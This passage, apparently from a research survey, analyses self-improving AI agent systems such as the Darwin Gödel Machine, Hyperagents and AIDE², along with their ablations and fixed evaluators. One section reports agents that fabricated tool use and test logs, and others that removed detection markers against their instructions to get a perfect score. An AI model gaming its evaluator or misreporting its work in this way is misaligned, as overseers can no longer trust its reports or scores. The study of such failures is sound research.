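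The program then passes one of the parent's failed problems to a separate language model, OpenAI's o1. The prompt contains the parent's code, the log of its attempt and the hidden tests it failed, and asks for one general improvement to the agent. People chose o1 and wrote the prompt. For SWE-bench they also wrote three standing goals, such as reducing the number of empty answers. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026), an analysis of the DGM's public logs, explains that the program sometimes assigns one of these goals instead of a failed problem. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes a successor that can revise this step, calls the original step a "handcrafted, fixed mechanism".

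The parent edits its own code to carry out o1's proposal. It can change its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model it runs on, the archive or the parent selection rule.

The child first attempts 10 problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on 200 in total. People set these stages and chose the problems. The first 60 all come from two Python projects, Django and Sphinx.

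A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This lenient acceptance rule is also fixed. Scores influence the search mainly through the choice of parents.

### Gains and ablations

The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 50.0% of the problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. The best independently checked open-source agent designed by people solved 51% of the same 200 problems. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Successful edits added a tool for viewing part of a file and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best.

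These results are from 2025, and the tests have since become largely saturated. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites later scores of 78.3% on the DGM's first 60 SWE-bench problems and 93.3% on Polyglot. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists several agents above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparisons within the experiment are therefore more informative now than the scores.

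Zhang and colleagues made three such comparisons, each changing one part of the procedure. The Polyglot scores here are for a subset of 50 problems, on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

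Without an archive there was almost no gain, because a bad edit hampered every later edit. When the first agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 when agents modified themselves. Nearly two thirds of the gain therefore didn't require self-modification, although it did require an AI to write the edits.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The version without self-modification and the version without the archive each cost about $10,000. Each SWE-bench figure apparently comes from a single run. Polyglot was much cheaper, and three DGM runs on it averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

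Some of the improvements carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the run, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench problems and the best agent solved 59.5%. But the best agent from the Polyglot run, which was tested with o3-mini during that run, beat the first agent by little more than one point when both ran on a Claude model. So the model and benchmark that people choose for a run can affect how widely its improvements apply.

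### Targeted repairs or lucky edits

The ablations don't show whether the edits helped on average. A rising best score could come from edits that usually help, or from a procedure that tries many mediocre edits and builds on those that happen to help. Rong He found a way to test part of this. Since the program draws the failed problem at random from the parent's failures, an edit that responds to that failure should fix it more often than it fixes the parent's other failures.

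In 12 of 145 edits, the child solved the problem that had prompted the edit. About 16 would be expected if the choice of problem made no difference. The test had a good chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points or more, so any targeting was probably weak. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file.

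The lack of targeting doesn't make the edits useless, since that proposal was sensible and the prompt had asked for general improvements. But the average SWE-bench edit raised the score by only 1.1 points. A typical one fixed about 7 of 58 problems and broke about 6 that the parent had solved. Rong He simulated the run with edits that were neutral on average, using the DGM's rules for choosing parents and admitting children. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Selection among neutral edits could therefore have produced the gain, though the simulation doesn't prove that it did.

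The earlier comparison with dog breeding gave agents credit for predicting which edits would help. If the DGM's predictions were only slightly better than chance, the human-written selection rules account for more of the improvement, and the DGM is more like dog breeding than that comparison suggested.

Attempts produced a working agent more often when agents edited themselves than when the first agent made every edit (49% against 33% on SWE-bench, and 75% against 23% on Polyglot). The first agent became less reliable at editing its descendants as they changed, while agents that edited themselves did not. But better agents did not make better edits, so self-modification helped mainly by increasing the number of working agents available for selection.

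The simulations also suggest how much the ablation scores could vary by chance. In 90% of simulated runs, the best score fell between 37% and 65% for the full DGM and between 31% and 59% with a fixed editor, so the observed gap between 50% and 39% could easily be chance. Without an archive, simulated runs stayed between 23% and 27%, so the evidence that the archive matters is much stronger.

### Selecting by lineage

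SICA and the DGM both choose parents on the assumption that an agent that does well on the benchmark will have productive descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the score each system uses to choose parents with the best score that an agent's descendants later reached. On the 60 SWE-bench problems, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM, so a mediocre agent can have better descendants than a high scorer.

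They proposed choosing parents by lineage instead. A clade, in biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent *a* is the score one can expect from the best member of its clade by the end of the run:

$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here *C(a)* is the final clade of *a*, and *U* is an agent's share of solved problems. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, under assumptions such as that only the final agent's score counts and that looking for proofs costs nothing. Nobody knows the true CMP during a run, so their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), estimates it by pooling the test results of the clade so far:

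$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{problems solved by the clade}}{\text{problems attempted by the clade}}$$

Suppose that one agent solves 30 of 60 problems and its two children solve 20 and 10. A second agent solves 24, but its children solve 30 and 33. The DGM's first factor favours the first agent. HGM's estimate is 0.33 for the first agent and 0.48 for the second, so HGM favours the second.

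HGM draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near that agent's estimate, and picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when the agent's clade has few test results, so clades with little evidence still get chances. The draws become less random as the budget runs out. After each test, HGM either creates another agent or keeps testing existing ones. Under the setting its designers chose, a run of 800 tests would produce about 55 agents.

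The new estimate predicted the success of descendants better. On the SWE-bench problems, its correlation with that success was 0.78 when agents with more test results counted for more. When all agents counted equally, it was 0.51, only slightly above SICA's 0.44. On Polyglot, HGM's correlation was much higher by either calculation.

Wang and colleagues then ran the three systems from the same first agent, which solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench problems. After 800 tests, SICA's best agent solved 30, the DGM's 32 and HGM's 34. On Polyglot, the score rose from 20.3% to 25.4% for SICA, 27.1% for the DGM and 30.5% for HGM. HGM scored highest on both benchmarks, but it beat the DGM by only two problems on SWE-bench. It also used less processor time on SWE-bench, 517 hours compared with the DGM's 1,231, partly because it ran edits and tests in parallel.

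A longer run on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified is better evidence that HGM finds useful changes. The run raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On problems from a related benchmark not used in the run, the resulting agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the first agent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6% with the same language model.

The loss from always editing the top-scoring agent, as SICA does, is less certain. It was about ten points in Zhang and colleagues' ablation, but in the later comparison SICA finished only 3.3 points behind the DGM, even though repeated errors had stopped it after 45% of its budget. SICA is also simpler and doesn't need a rule for exploring weak agents. Zhang and colleagues' ablations did not include a version that picks parents with equal odds, which would show how much using scores to choose parents improves results.

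In some settings the search procedure hardly matters, and results depend more on what the system can find to fix. Rong He had a small language model revise its own instructions over eight steps, in three ways: by rewriting everything, by rewriting one part at a time, and with an existing prompt optimiser. When the instructions contained a planted faulty rule, accuracy on new questions rose by 13 to 15 points with all three methods. Without the planted rule, no method raised it by more than a point.

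The choice of what the system may edit had a larger effect. In an earlier experiment, the same model saw one failed question and its correct answer, then revised instructions that contained no faulty rule. Unlike the DGM's edits, these revisions were targeted, fixing the question shown 52% of the time and other failed questions 27% of the time. Yet the average score fell by 19 points, largely because many revisions rewrote the line that controlled the length and format of answers. In the later experiment, the model could not edit that line, and single revisions of instructions without a faulty rule lowered the average score by at most a point. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but protecting that line probably prevented most of the damage.

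### AlphaEvolve and the longer loop

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, usually improves something other than itself. It keeps a population of candidate programs for solving a given problem. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator "typically provided by the user" scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer also supplies instructions and a first program, and how only correct, top-ranked programs return to the population. AlphaEvolve's rule for admitting programs is therefore much stricter than the DGM's, which accepts anything that still works.

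AlphaEvolve may still contribute indirectly to its own improvement. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's applications, and Robeyns and colleagues point out that such results may speed up the training of the system's underlying language model. Someone must first adopt the better code and use it to train a new model. People then select twice, through the evaluator and when they decide which results to adopt.

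Burtsev's definition includes the research staff, so the whole process of getting from a faster program to a better model could count as recursive self-improvement. Liu and colleagues would ask whether the improver had changed. A faster matrix multiplication algorithm would save training time, but it wouldn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next one unless the time saved was used to train a better model.

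### Choices made between runs

Zhang and colleagues describe the DGM's result as "fully autonomous self-improvement without human intervention". This fairly describes selection within a run, where the researchers monitored the agents for safety but a program chose the parents and decided which children survived. The claim does not cover the procedure itself, which people designed and adjusted using what they learned from earlier runs.

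Some of this work is visible in the paper. The DGM's designers based the 40% threshold for further testing on the noise in preliminary runs, and preliminary tests also guided their choice of Claude for SWE-bench. The prompt for o1 contains much advice, including a warning against a type of loop that can leave the agent stuck. An extra instruction for Polyglot prohibits two settings, `minItems` and `maxItems`, in tool definitions. The best agent from the SWE-bench run had used both settings in its file viewer, so someone had probably seen a similar edit fail with a different model. The designers could make such corrections before the next run, whereas Lenat made them each morning.

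People who use AlphaEvolve can spend far longer on such adjustments. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts worked for many months to find constraints and scoring schemes that would guide it towards valid solutions. An evaluator that seems to have been chosen once, before a run, may therefore be the last of many that people tried.

These adjustments can matter more than the search itself. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that much simpler systems did as well as or better than elaborate systems that evolve code in every domain tested. For problems about mathematical bounds, the range of programs the search could consider made far more difference than the search algorithm. The knowledge people put into the prompts also strongly affected how quickly a search succeeded.

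Researchers also select between projects. HGM builds on the DGM's published code and starts with the same first agent, but replaces the rule for choosing parents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes another variant, which evolves agents by comparing them. If researchers keep the rules that produce higher scores and drop the rest, the selection rules themselves have been evolving through human selection.

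Restarts can also inflate a result unintentionally. If someone runs the same procedure five times and reports only the best run, that score will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. That is about 3 points given the spread of the three Polyglot runs, and about 10 given the spread in Rong He's simulations of the SWE-bench run. Ten points is roughly the DGM's lead over its version with a fixed editor. Nothing suggests that Zhang and colleagues picked their best run, but effects of this size make the number of discarded runs important.

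To measure this second kind of selection, researchers would first need a record of every run, including abandoned ones, and of the changes people made after each. A more direct control would be to freeze the whole procedure, including prompts and thresholds, and run it several times on a benchmark its designers had never used. Rong He did something similar on a small scale by fixing the analysis plan for the later experiment in advance, logging every amendment, and scoring the results on questions withheld from the editing model.

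Researchers could also measure how much the tuning helped. They could draw the settings at random from a plausible range, remove the designers' advice from the prompt, and compare the average result with that of the tuned version. Each ablated version should get as many trial runs and as much human attention as the full system. Otherwise the full system may perform better because people spent more time on it.

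Ten frozen runs of the DGM on SWE-bench would cost about $220,000 at 2025 prices. Polyglot would be more practical, since testing an agent on 60 problems there cost about $5, compared with $350 on SWE-bench. People's adjustments between runs would have been mostly for convenience if a frozen procedure achieved similar gains on unfamiliar tasks, but would have contributed to the improvement if most of the gains disappeared.

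## Experiments with systems that rewrite their own search rules

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) could rewrite their own code, but people fixed the rules of the search, such as how the program diagnosed failures and chose parents for new agents. Several later systems can rewrite some of these rules themselves. If the rewritten rules work as well as the human-written ones, the search depends on having good rules but not necessarily on people writing them. These systems still need a way to decide which new rules to keep, and so far they have nearly always used another rule that people wrote.

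### From step sizes to improver programs

Computer scientists had a simple version of this by the 1970s. An evolution strategy improves a list of numbers, such as the dimensions of a machine part, by changing them at random and keeping the best results. The best size for the changes depends on the problem and usually shrinks as the search closes in on a solution. Instead of setting it by hand, researchers let each candidate *x* carry its own step size *σ*, which changes at random just before the candidate does:

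$$\sigma' = \sigma\,e^{\tau z_0}, \qquad x' = x + \sigma' z$$

Here *z*<sub>0</sub> and *z* are random draws from a bell curve. The algorithm doesn't score step sizes directly, but good ones spread the way useful mutation rates do in nature. The programmer still sets *τ*, which controls how quickly step sizes change, and decides what counts as a better result.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could in principle rewrite even the part of itself that searches for rewrites. As Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), it has to prove that making a rewrite brings higher expected utility than not making it. Without the rewrite, the machine would keep searching, so the proof also has to show that waiting for a better one isn't worth it. People supply the utility function and the axioms. Later systems test their rewrites rather than proving that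 they are worth making.

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer that Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, used a language model to rewrite its own search rules. Its improver was a short program that asked the model for several better versions of a piece of code and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers then had the improver work on its own code. They scored each improver by how well it improved other programs on tasks they had chosen. EvoX, a more recent system that Srikanth and colleagues mention, evolves its own search strategy.

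### A task agent and a meta agent in one program

*Hyperagents* drops the DGM's key assumption that agents which get better at their task also get better at editing themselves. It would fail if the task were writing poetry, for example. The DGM's successor, DGM-H, therefore divides each agent into a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the code. Both are part of a single program, called a hyperagent, so the meta agent can also edit itself.

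The first hyperagent is very simple. Its task agent answers with one call to a language model. Its meta agent has a shell and a file editor. It also receives the locations of the code and past results, the number of iterations remaining, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. The rest of the loop works much as in the DGM, except that no separate model proposes the edits.

The meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow and the number of model calls, within a time limit for each iteration. It can't change the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying language model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments it also can't change the parent selection rule, which is close to the DGM's but sets its midpoint at the average of the three highest scores so far instead of a fixed 50%.

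DGM-H fits Liu and colleagues' definition better than the DGM does, because it can revise the part of the improver that decides what to change, and later generations inherit the revisions. It still cannot change the parts that evaluate and select.

The researchers tested DGM-H on two kinds of work besides programming. In paper review, an agent predicts whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward and were then tested on making the robot raise its body as high as possible. The scores below are medians over five runs, on test problems that the agents had not seen before. The first hyperagent scored 0 in paper review and 0.060 in robotics.

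| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM-H, first meta agent makes every edit | 0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

With a frozen meta agent, DGM-H made no progress on paper review in most runs and about half the usual progress in robotics. In the DGM's own ablation, a frozen editor still achieved nearly two thirds of the full system's gain on SWE-bench. Freezing probably hurt the DGM less because its editor always received a detailed diagnosis from a human-written prompt, while DGM-H's first meta agent had one line of instruction. An improver has more to gain from rewriting itself when people have put less into its first version.

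The starting score of 0 on paper review makes the gain look larger than it was. The first task agent scored 0 because its answers were not in the required format, so the program couldn't read them. In one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so most of the rise from 0 to 0.710 probably came from producing readable answers, and perhaps 0.2 of it from better judgement.

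The comparison with the hand-adapted DGM is more informative about human selection. The researchers had rewritten that system's prompt for diagnosing failures to cover the task agent's code and describe the new tasks. DGM-H scored higher on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. On Polyglot, the programming benchmark for which people had already tuned the DGM, the two systems improved by about the same amount. On the full benchmark, DGM-H rose 18.3 points, from 8.4% to 26.7%, and the DGM rose 16.5 points. The human-written diagnostic procedure was useful, but a system that started without one could write its own and do about as well.

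### Measuring the improver with improvement@k

A rising task score doesn't show that a system has become better at improving, since a fixed improver could also have produced it. *Hyperagents* therefore introduces improvement@k. A meta agent *M* starts from a task agent *A* and produces up to *k* new task agents, without changing itself. If *A*\* is the one that does best on validation problems and *S* is the score on test problems, then

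$$\text{imp@}k = S(A^*) - S(A)$$

The researchers tested the meta agents on a task that none had worked on, grading solutions to math olympiad problems, and gave each one 50 attempts. The first meta agent and the agents from the hand-adapted DGM both had a median improvement@50 of 0. Meta agents that had evolved in DGM-H on paper review and robotics reached 0.630.

A further test moved the two halves of the evolved hyperagent to the new task separately. The meta agent alone gave 0.620, and the task agent alone gave 0.100, with a wide confidence interval that reached 0.560. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the meta agent. The evolved meta agents had built logs of past scores and a memory for lessons. One entry described an earlier paper reviewer as the most accurate but too harsh, and proposed combining it with a more balanced one.

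This is the best evidence so far that a loop can produce a better improver and that the improvement carries over to new work, but it has limits. The first grader also scored 0 because of its format, so the 0.630 partly reflects fixing that fault. DGM-H started from scratch could fix it too, given more time. After 200 iterations it reached 0.610, compared with 0.640 for DGM-H started from evolved hyperagents, and the difference was not significant. The evolved meta agents may therefore have improved the grader faster without being able to improve it further.

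The measure also counts attempts instead of computing power, and an evolved meta agent can use more model calls in each attempt. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) added to DGM-H a program that forecasts how a proposed edit will affect each task. If the forecast is worse than the parent's score, the meta agent gets one chance to revise the edit before it is tested. On Polyglot, this raised the best score so far, averaged over 40 generations, from 0.210 to 0.306, a gain of 46%, but the gain was 11% when both systems were limited to the same number of tokens.

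The researchers also used a human-written rule to choose which meta agents to transfer. From each run, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most over it, giving less weight to improvements that took more generations to appear. The transferred meta agents had therefore already been selected for their ability to produce improvements.

Human designs also helped. A human-written grader scored 0.670 on the same olympiad problems, higher than DGM-H reached from scratch. When DGM-H started from that grader and an evolved meta agent, it reached 0.700. On the full benchmark, the human-written grader was right 56.1% of the time and DGM-H's revised version 60.1%.

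### Letting the system choose parents

In a separate experiment in the appendix to *Hyperagents*, DGM-H could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. It began by choosing parents at random, and at each iteration it used the newest agent's version of the rule to choose the next parent. The researchers compared this with random choice throughout and with the usual hand-written rule. Each score is an average across paper review and robotics, and the first agent's average was 0.030.

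| Parent selection | Median score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then open to revision | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Hand-written rule | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was significant over five runs. If the measured differences are real, the system recovered about 60% of the human rule's advantage over random choice. The random version gave every parent equal odds, which the DGM experiments never tested. It achieved about four fifths of the total gain, so most of the progress here didn't depend on a clever parent selection rule.

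The system's own rules were sensible. In all five runs it soon replaced random choice with some version of UCB, short for upper confidence bound, a well-known method for dividing effort between options that have done well and options that are still uncertain. A typical version gave each agent the priority

$$\text{score} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}$$

where *n* is the number of children the agent has, *N* the total number of children and *c* the weight on exploration. Later versions added bonuses for recent or unusual agents, and some explored more when progress stalled. By contrast, Eurisko's edits to its own main loop had always caused bugs.

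*Hyperagents* attributes the remaining shortfall to rules that became complicated and sensitive. The set-up may also have contributed, because the newest agent's selection rule always took effect, whether or not it produced good results. The meta agent could look at past results and correct a bad rule, but the search didn't compare rules with one another as it compared agents.

Two further additions to DGM-H suggest that both humans and machines could write better search rules for it. *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) added a hand-designed memory that records what kind of change each edit made and whether the score rose or fell, then shows later meta agents what helped and what failed in other branches. Another component regularly lists kinds of change that the search has neglected. The median score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 on paper review and from 0.37 to 0.40 in robotics.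 The best agent also appeared in fewer iterations, for instance 36 instead of 100 on paper review. However, Bhutani and colleagues took the DGM-H figures for these two tasks from the original paper instead of rerunning DGM-H, and MetaShare also had a filter that rejected unsuitable edits.

DGM-H had already developed its own memory, so the human contribution improved on something the system could partly work out itself. Xie and colleagues also added a forecaster, which the system then improved. Every few generations, a meta agent rewrites the forecaster using its past errors. The rewritten versions predicted later results better in 19 of 28 comparisons, compared with 14 expected by chance.

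### Two tests of a revised improver

The most direct way to test a revised improver is to give it and another improver the same system to work on. Two papers from September 2026 report such tests, with different comparison improvers and different results.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a revised improver with its earlier version. The system, MetaRSI-v1, can create training data from a model's own attempts, edit the harness, or retrain the model. A scheduler decides which of these to do next. It can also have the instructions for each operation rewritten, which alters how that operation diagnoses failures and proposes changes. After each round of improvement, called a term, a meta agent reads the whole record and revises the scheduler's instructions. The model being improved, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays all of these roles.

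In one term, MetaRSI-v1 used a scheduler to order its three operations and raised the model's average score on four benchmarks of programming, science and mathematics by 10.9 points. With the same budget, an order fixed by people raised it by 7.3 points. A random order that avoided invalid sequences raised it by 4.5. Each figure is an average over five runs.

In the second term, the researchers tested two improvers on the improved model. The original improver raised the model's score by a further 4.9 points, and the version that the meta agent had revised raised it by 7.2. The revised improver did better on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. After five terms, the total gain was 26.2 points with revisions to the improver and 20.7 without.

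The gains still shrank from term to term. They fell from 7.2 points in the second term to 1.4 in the fifth with revisions, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without them. A better improver slowed the decline but didn't reverse it. Tan and colleagues think this decline should be expected from a loop that draws on a fixed stock of ability.

Two features of the design may make the revised improver look better than it is. Both improvers had the same budget for making improvements, but the meta agent's work had a separate budget, so the comparison doesn't show whether the revision was worth the extra resources. The meta agent had also just studied a term on the same four benchmarks, so it may have learned what works on them. Unlike the transfer test of DGM-H, this test doesn't show whether the revised improver would also be better elsewhere.

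Srikanth and colleagues set a harder standard with their system, AIDE². Its inner agent tries to improve pieces of code, such as a program that trains a model, on a fixed budget for each task. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, and the new version replaces the old one only if its solutions do better on data that the inner agent can't see. The outer agent was AIDE<sub>human</sub>, a commercial research agent that people had developed over two years.

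The loop changed the inner agent's search rules a lot. The first inner agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final one divided its effort among five styles of solution, mostly using an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, and every five steps it tried a different style on the best solution so far. The main run produced 100 agents in eight days and accepted seven rewrites, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE<sub>human</sub> scored 0.749 on the same measure.

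Not every surviving rule had an effect. The final agent had a penalty meant to stop it from picking a solution that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed its runs, they found the penalty never changed its choice, because the solutions ranked in the same order with or without it. The outer loop evaluated each rewrite only as a whole, so it could keep a useless rule that was in the same rewrite as useful ones.

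Srikanth and colleagues then tested the improver in what they call the ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps, AIDE<sub>47</sub>, and moved it to the outer loop, where it rewrote a copy of itself. In the comparison runs, AIDE<sub>human</sub> rewrote the same agent. Each did three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE<sub>47</sub> in the outer loop and 0.782 with AIDE<sub>human</sub>. AIDE<sub>47</sub> got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE<sub>human</sub>, but the researchers consider this difference inconclusive too, with only three runs each.

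Tying with two years of human engineering would be an achievement if more runs confirmed it. It still wouldn't show that the loop had made the inner agent better at running the outer loop, because nobody tested the original inner agent in that role. That agent might have reached 0.780 too. Adding it as a third competitor would make the AIDE² test more like the one for MetaRSI-v1, which compared the system with its own starting point.

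Cost is the main obstacle. The six runs of the ignition test together had about three times as many steps as the main run, and would take about 24 days one after another at the same pace. A decisive test would need more runs and a separate evaluation of each final agent on outside benchmarks, which Srikanth and colleagues call prohibitively costly. Each step of the outer loop runs a whole research agent on many tasks, and chance affects both the agent's search and its grade.

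### The regress of outer rules

If a fixed program edits an agent, a second program can edit the first, but then the second program is fixed. *Hyperagents* points out that this leads to an infinite regress, and avoids it by making the editor part of the program it edits. An editor that can change itself still needs some way to judge whether a change was good, and each system in the table leaves that decision to something outside the part it can rewrite.

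| System | What it can rewrite | What decides whether a rewrite lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | Step size | Fitness of the offspring |
| Gödel machine | All of its code | A proof from given axioms about a given utility function |
| STOP | The improver program | Scores on chosen tasks |
| DGM-H | Task agent and meta agent | Scores and a fixed parent selection rule |
| DGM-H with forecasts | Also the forecaster | For the forecaster, its errors on later edits |
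| AIDE² | The inner agent, including its search rules | Highest grade on hidden data |
| MetaRSI-v1 | The model, its harness and training data, and the scheduler's instructions | Fixed checks, and a release rule based on a fixed evaluator |

MetaRSI-v1 explicitly stops the regress at the meta agent, which revises the scheduler but is never revised itself. The design also prevents every level from changing the evaluator, because a system that can change how it is scored can raise its score without getting better.

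The regress shows that some outer rule always remains, but not that the rule has much influence or that a person has to write it. Researchers can test both, as with any human choice, by replacing the rule with an arbitrary one or one that the system wrote.

By that test, some human rules in these experiments did little that the system couldn't do itself. DGM-H replaced the DGM's human-written diagnosis without a measurable loss, and MetaRSI-v1's scheduler did better than an order set by people. The hand-written parent selection rule may have helped DGM-H, but five runs were too few to tell. Keeping an archive clearly mattered, because DGM-H made little or no progress in most runs without one. Nobody has let the system decide whether to keep an archive, so it is unclear whether it would keep one.

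Even when parents were chosen at random, the meta agent could still read past results when it planned an edit, and the researchers still used validation scores to pick the final agent. SelfSearch, described in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), comes closer to removing scores. Its agents modify themselves using records of earlier self-modifications, with no reward from the final task during the search. The average agent still became more successful in all six settings tested. Because this average covers the whole population, the gain can't come from picking out a few lucky agents, as much of the DGM's gain may have. People still chose the tasks used to measure success.

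Human choices may also enter through the language models' training data. Both DGM-H and AIDE² arrived at versions of UCB, which computer scientists published in 2002 and which was almost certainly in that data. Nobody told either system to use UCB, so in that sense the choice was its own, but this is weak evidence that these systems could invent good search rules that people hadn't already worked out. A stronger test would use a problem on which the best published rules are known to work badly.

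In some projects, people do the outermost level of rewriting. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes an automated search for better code that ran for hours or days at a time with a fixed harness. A team of one researcher and the system's developers then rewrote the harness. In AIDE², the outer agent does this job, so one could test how much the team contributed by giving an agent the same harness and records and having it make the next rewrite instead.

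## Experiments with systems that rewrite their own evaluator

DGM-H and the other systems that rewrote their search rules could not change their evaluators. This restriction makes sense because a bad evaluator is harder to detect than a bad search rule. If a loop adopts a poor rule for choosing parents, its agents score worse on the unchanged test. A poor evaluator can raise scores even as the agents get worse, as when a paper reviewer that accepts everything gives every writer a perfect score.

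Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. In 14 of them, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those report no fixed outside reference that governs the changes. Scores from different rounds of such a system are not comparable, so they can rise solely because the standard changed. In one self-play study cited in the paper, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed the same.

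### A check that an agent disabled

An agent can defeat an evaluator without permission to change it. For example, Sakana AI reports that some of the DGM's agents claimed to have used tools that they had not used. One wrote a fake log of its unit tests running and passing. The log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code changes as tested.

The researchers wrote a function to score agents on such false reports and had the DGM improve that score. The function relied on markers the researchers had added to detect real tool use. Many of the resulting edits addressed the problem, but some agents removed the markers, although their instructions explicitly prohibited this. The function could then no longer detect false reports, and one of these agents received a perfect score.

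The agent didn't need to change the scoring formula, because the markers were in code it could edit. Locking an evaluator therefore requires locking whatever the evaluator reads as well. The researchers noticed the tampering because the DGM keeps a record of every change, and they would have kept the agent if they had looked only at its score.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator

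A locked evaluator, however, limits how far an agent can improve, as SICA's scoring formula did. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student, explains in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that this happens because a test defines progress as well as measuring it. Some kinds of work also have no test. For instance, there are records of which research papers reviewers accepted, but no benchmark can score a newly written one.

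Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge. The name comes from a 1973 hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each version in the system's archive contains task agents, evaluators and a meta agent that can edit all of the code, including its own. In the paper-writing experiment, the task agent is a writer and the evaluator is a reviewer. The loop works as follows:

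1. The program freezes one reviewer, which judges all the papers that the writers produce.
2. Meanwhile, the meta agent keeps editing both writers and reviewers. The program tests the new reviewers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted verdicts.
3. At a checkpoint, the program compares the frozen reviewer with its challengers on the anchor. The best one takes over, and a tie leaves the old reviewer in place.
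4. The program erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps scores from other sources, such as executable tests, and rescores an old version only when the search returns to it.
5. The new reviewer stays frozen until the next checkpoint. Each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before.

The comparison in the third step is deliberately cautious. If an evaluator has judged *S* anchor examples correctly and *F* incorrectly, its score is

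$$\text{5th percentile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\;1+F)$$

which is a low estimate of its true accuracy. An evaluator with 8 correct verdicts out of 10 gets about 0.53, while one with 75 out of 100 gets about 0.67 and would win.

The erasure in the fourth step keeps the search from adding a lenient reviewer's verdicts to a strict one's. When the researchers turned it off, outdated scores accumulated and the replacements stopped.

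People chose the anchors, and the meta agent could not change them or the replacement rule. For paper reviewing, the anchor that governed replacement was 100 papers with known decisions, half of them acceptances. For grading mathematical proofs, it was 100 proofs with human grades. In one of the two programming experiments, it was 100 pull requests (proposed code changes) that people had accepted or rejected. In the other, it was 114 patches, half of which had passed a benchmark's tests. The failing patches passed 91% of the tests on average.

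An anchor also limits how far evaluators can improve. If the program measured every evaluator without noise on the same *N* equally weighted examples, each replacement would have to get at least one more example right than its predecessor, so there could be at most *N* replacements. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that even a good anchor confines evaluators to the distinctions it contains, and that going further requires an additional objective.

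They added one in the paper-writing and DeepSWE experiments. After a replacement, the papers that the old reviewer had accepted go into a pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. The score becomes

$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}p_{+} + \tfrac{1}{4}p_{-} + \tfrac{1}{4}r$$

where *p*<sub>+</sub> is the reviewer's accuracy on anchor papers that deserve acceptance, *p*<sub>−</sub> its accuracy on those that deserve rejection, and *r* the share of the pool that it rejects. So a quarter of the standard rests on the assumption that the pooled papers were bad, which no person had checked.

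### Gains with an evolving evaluator

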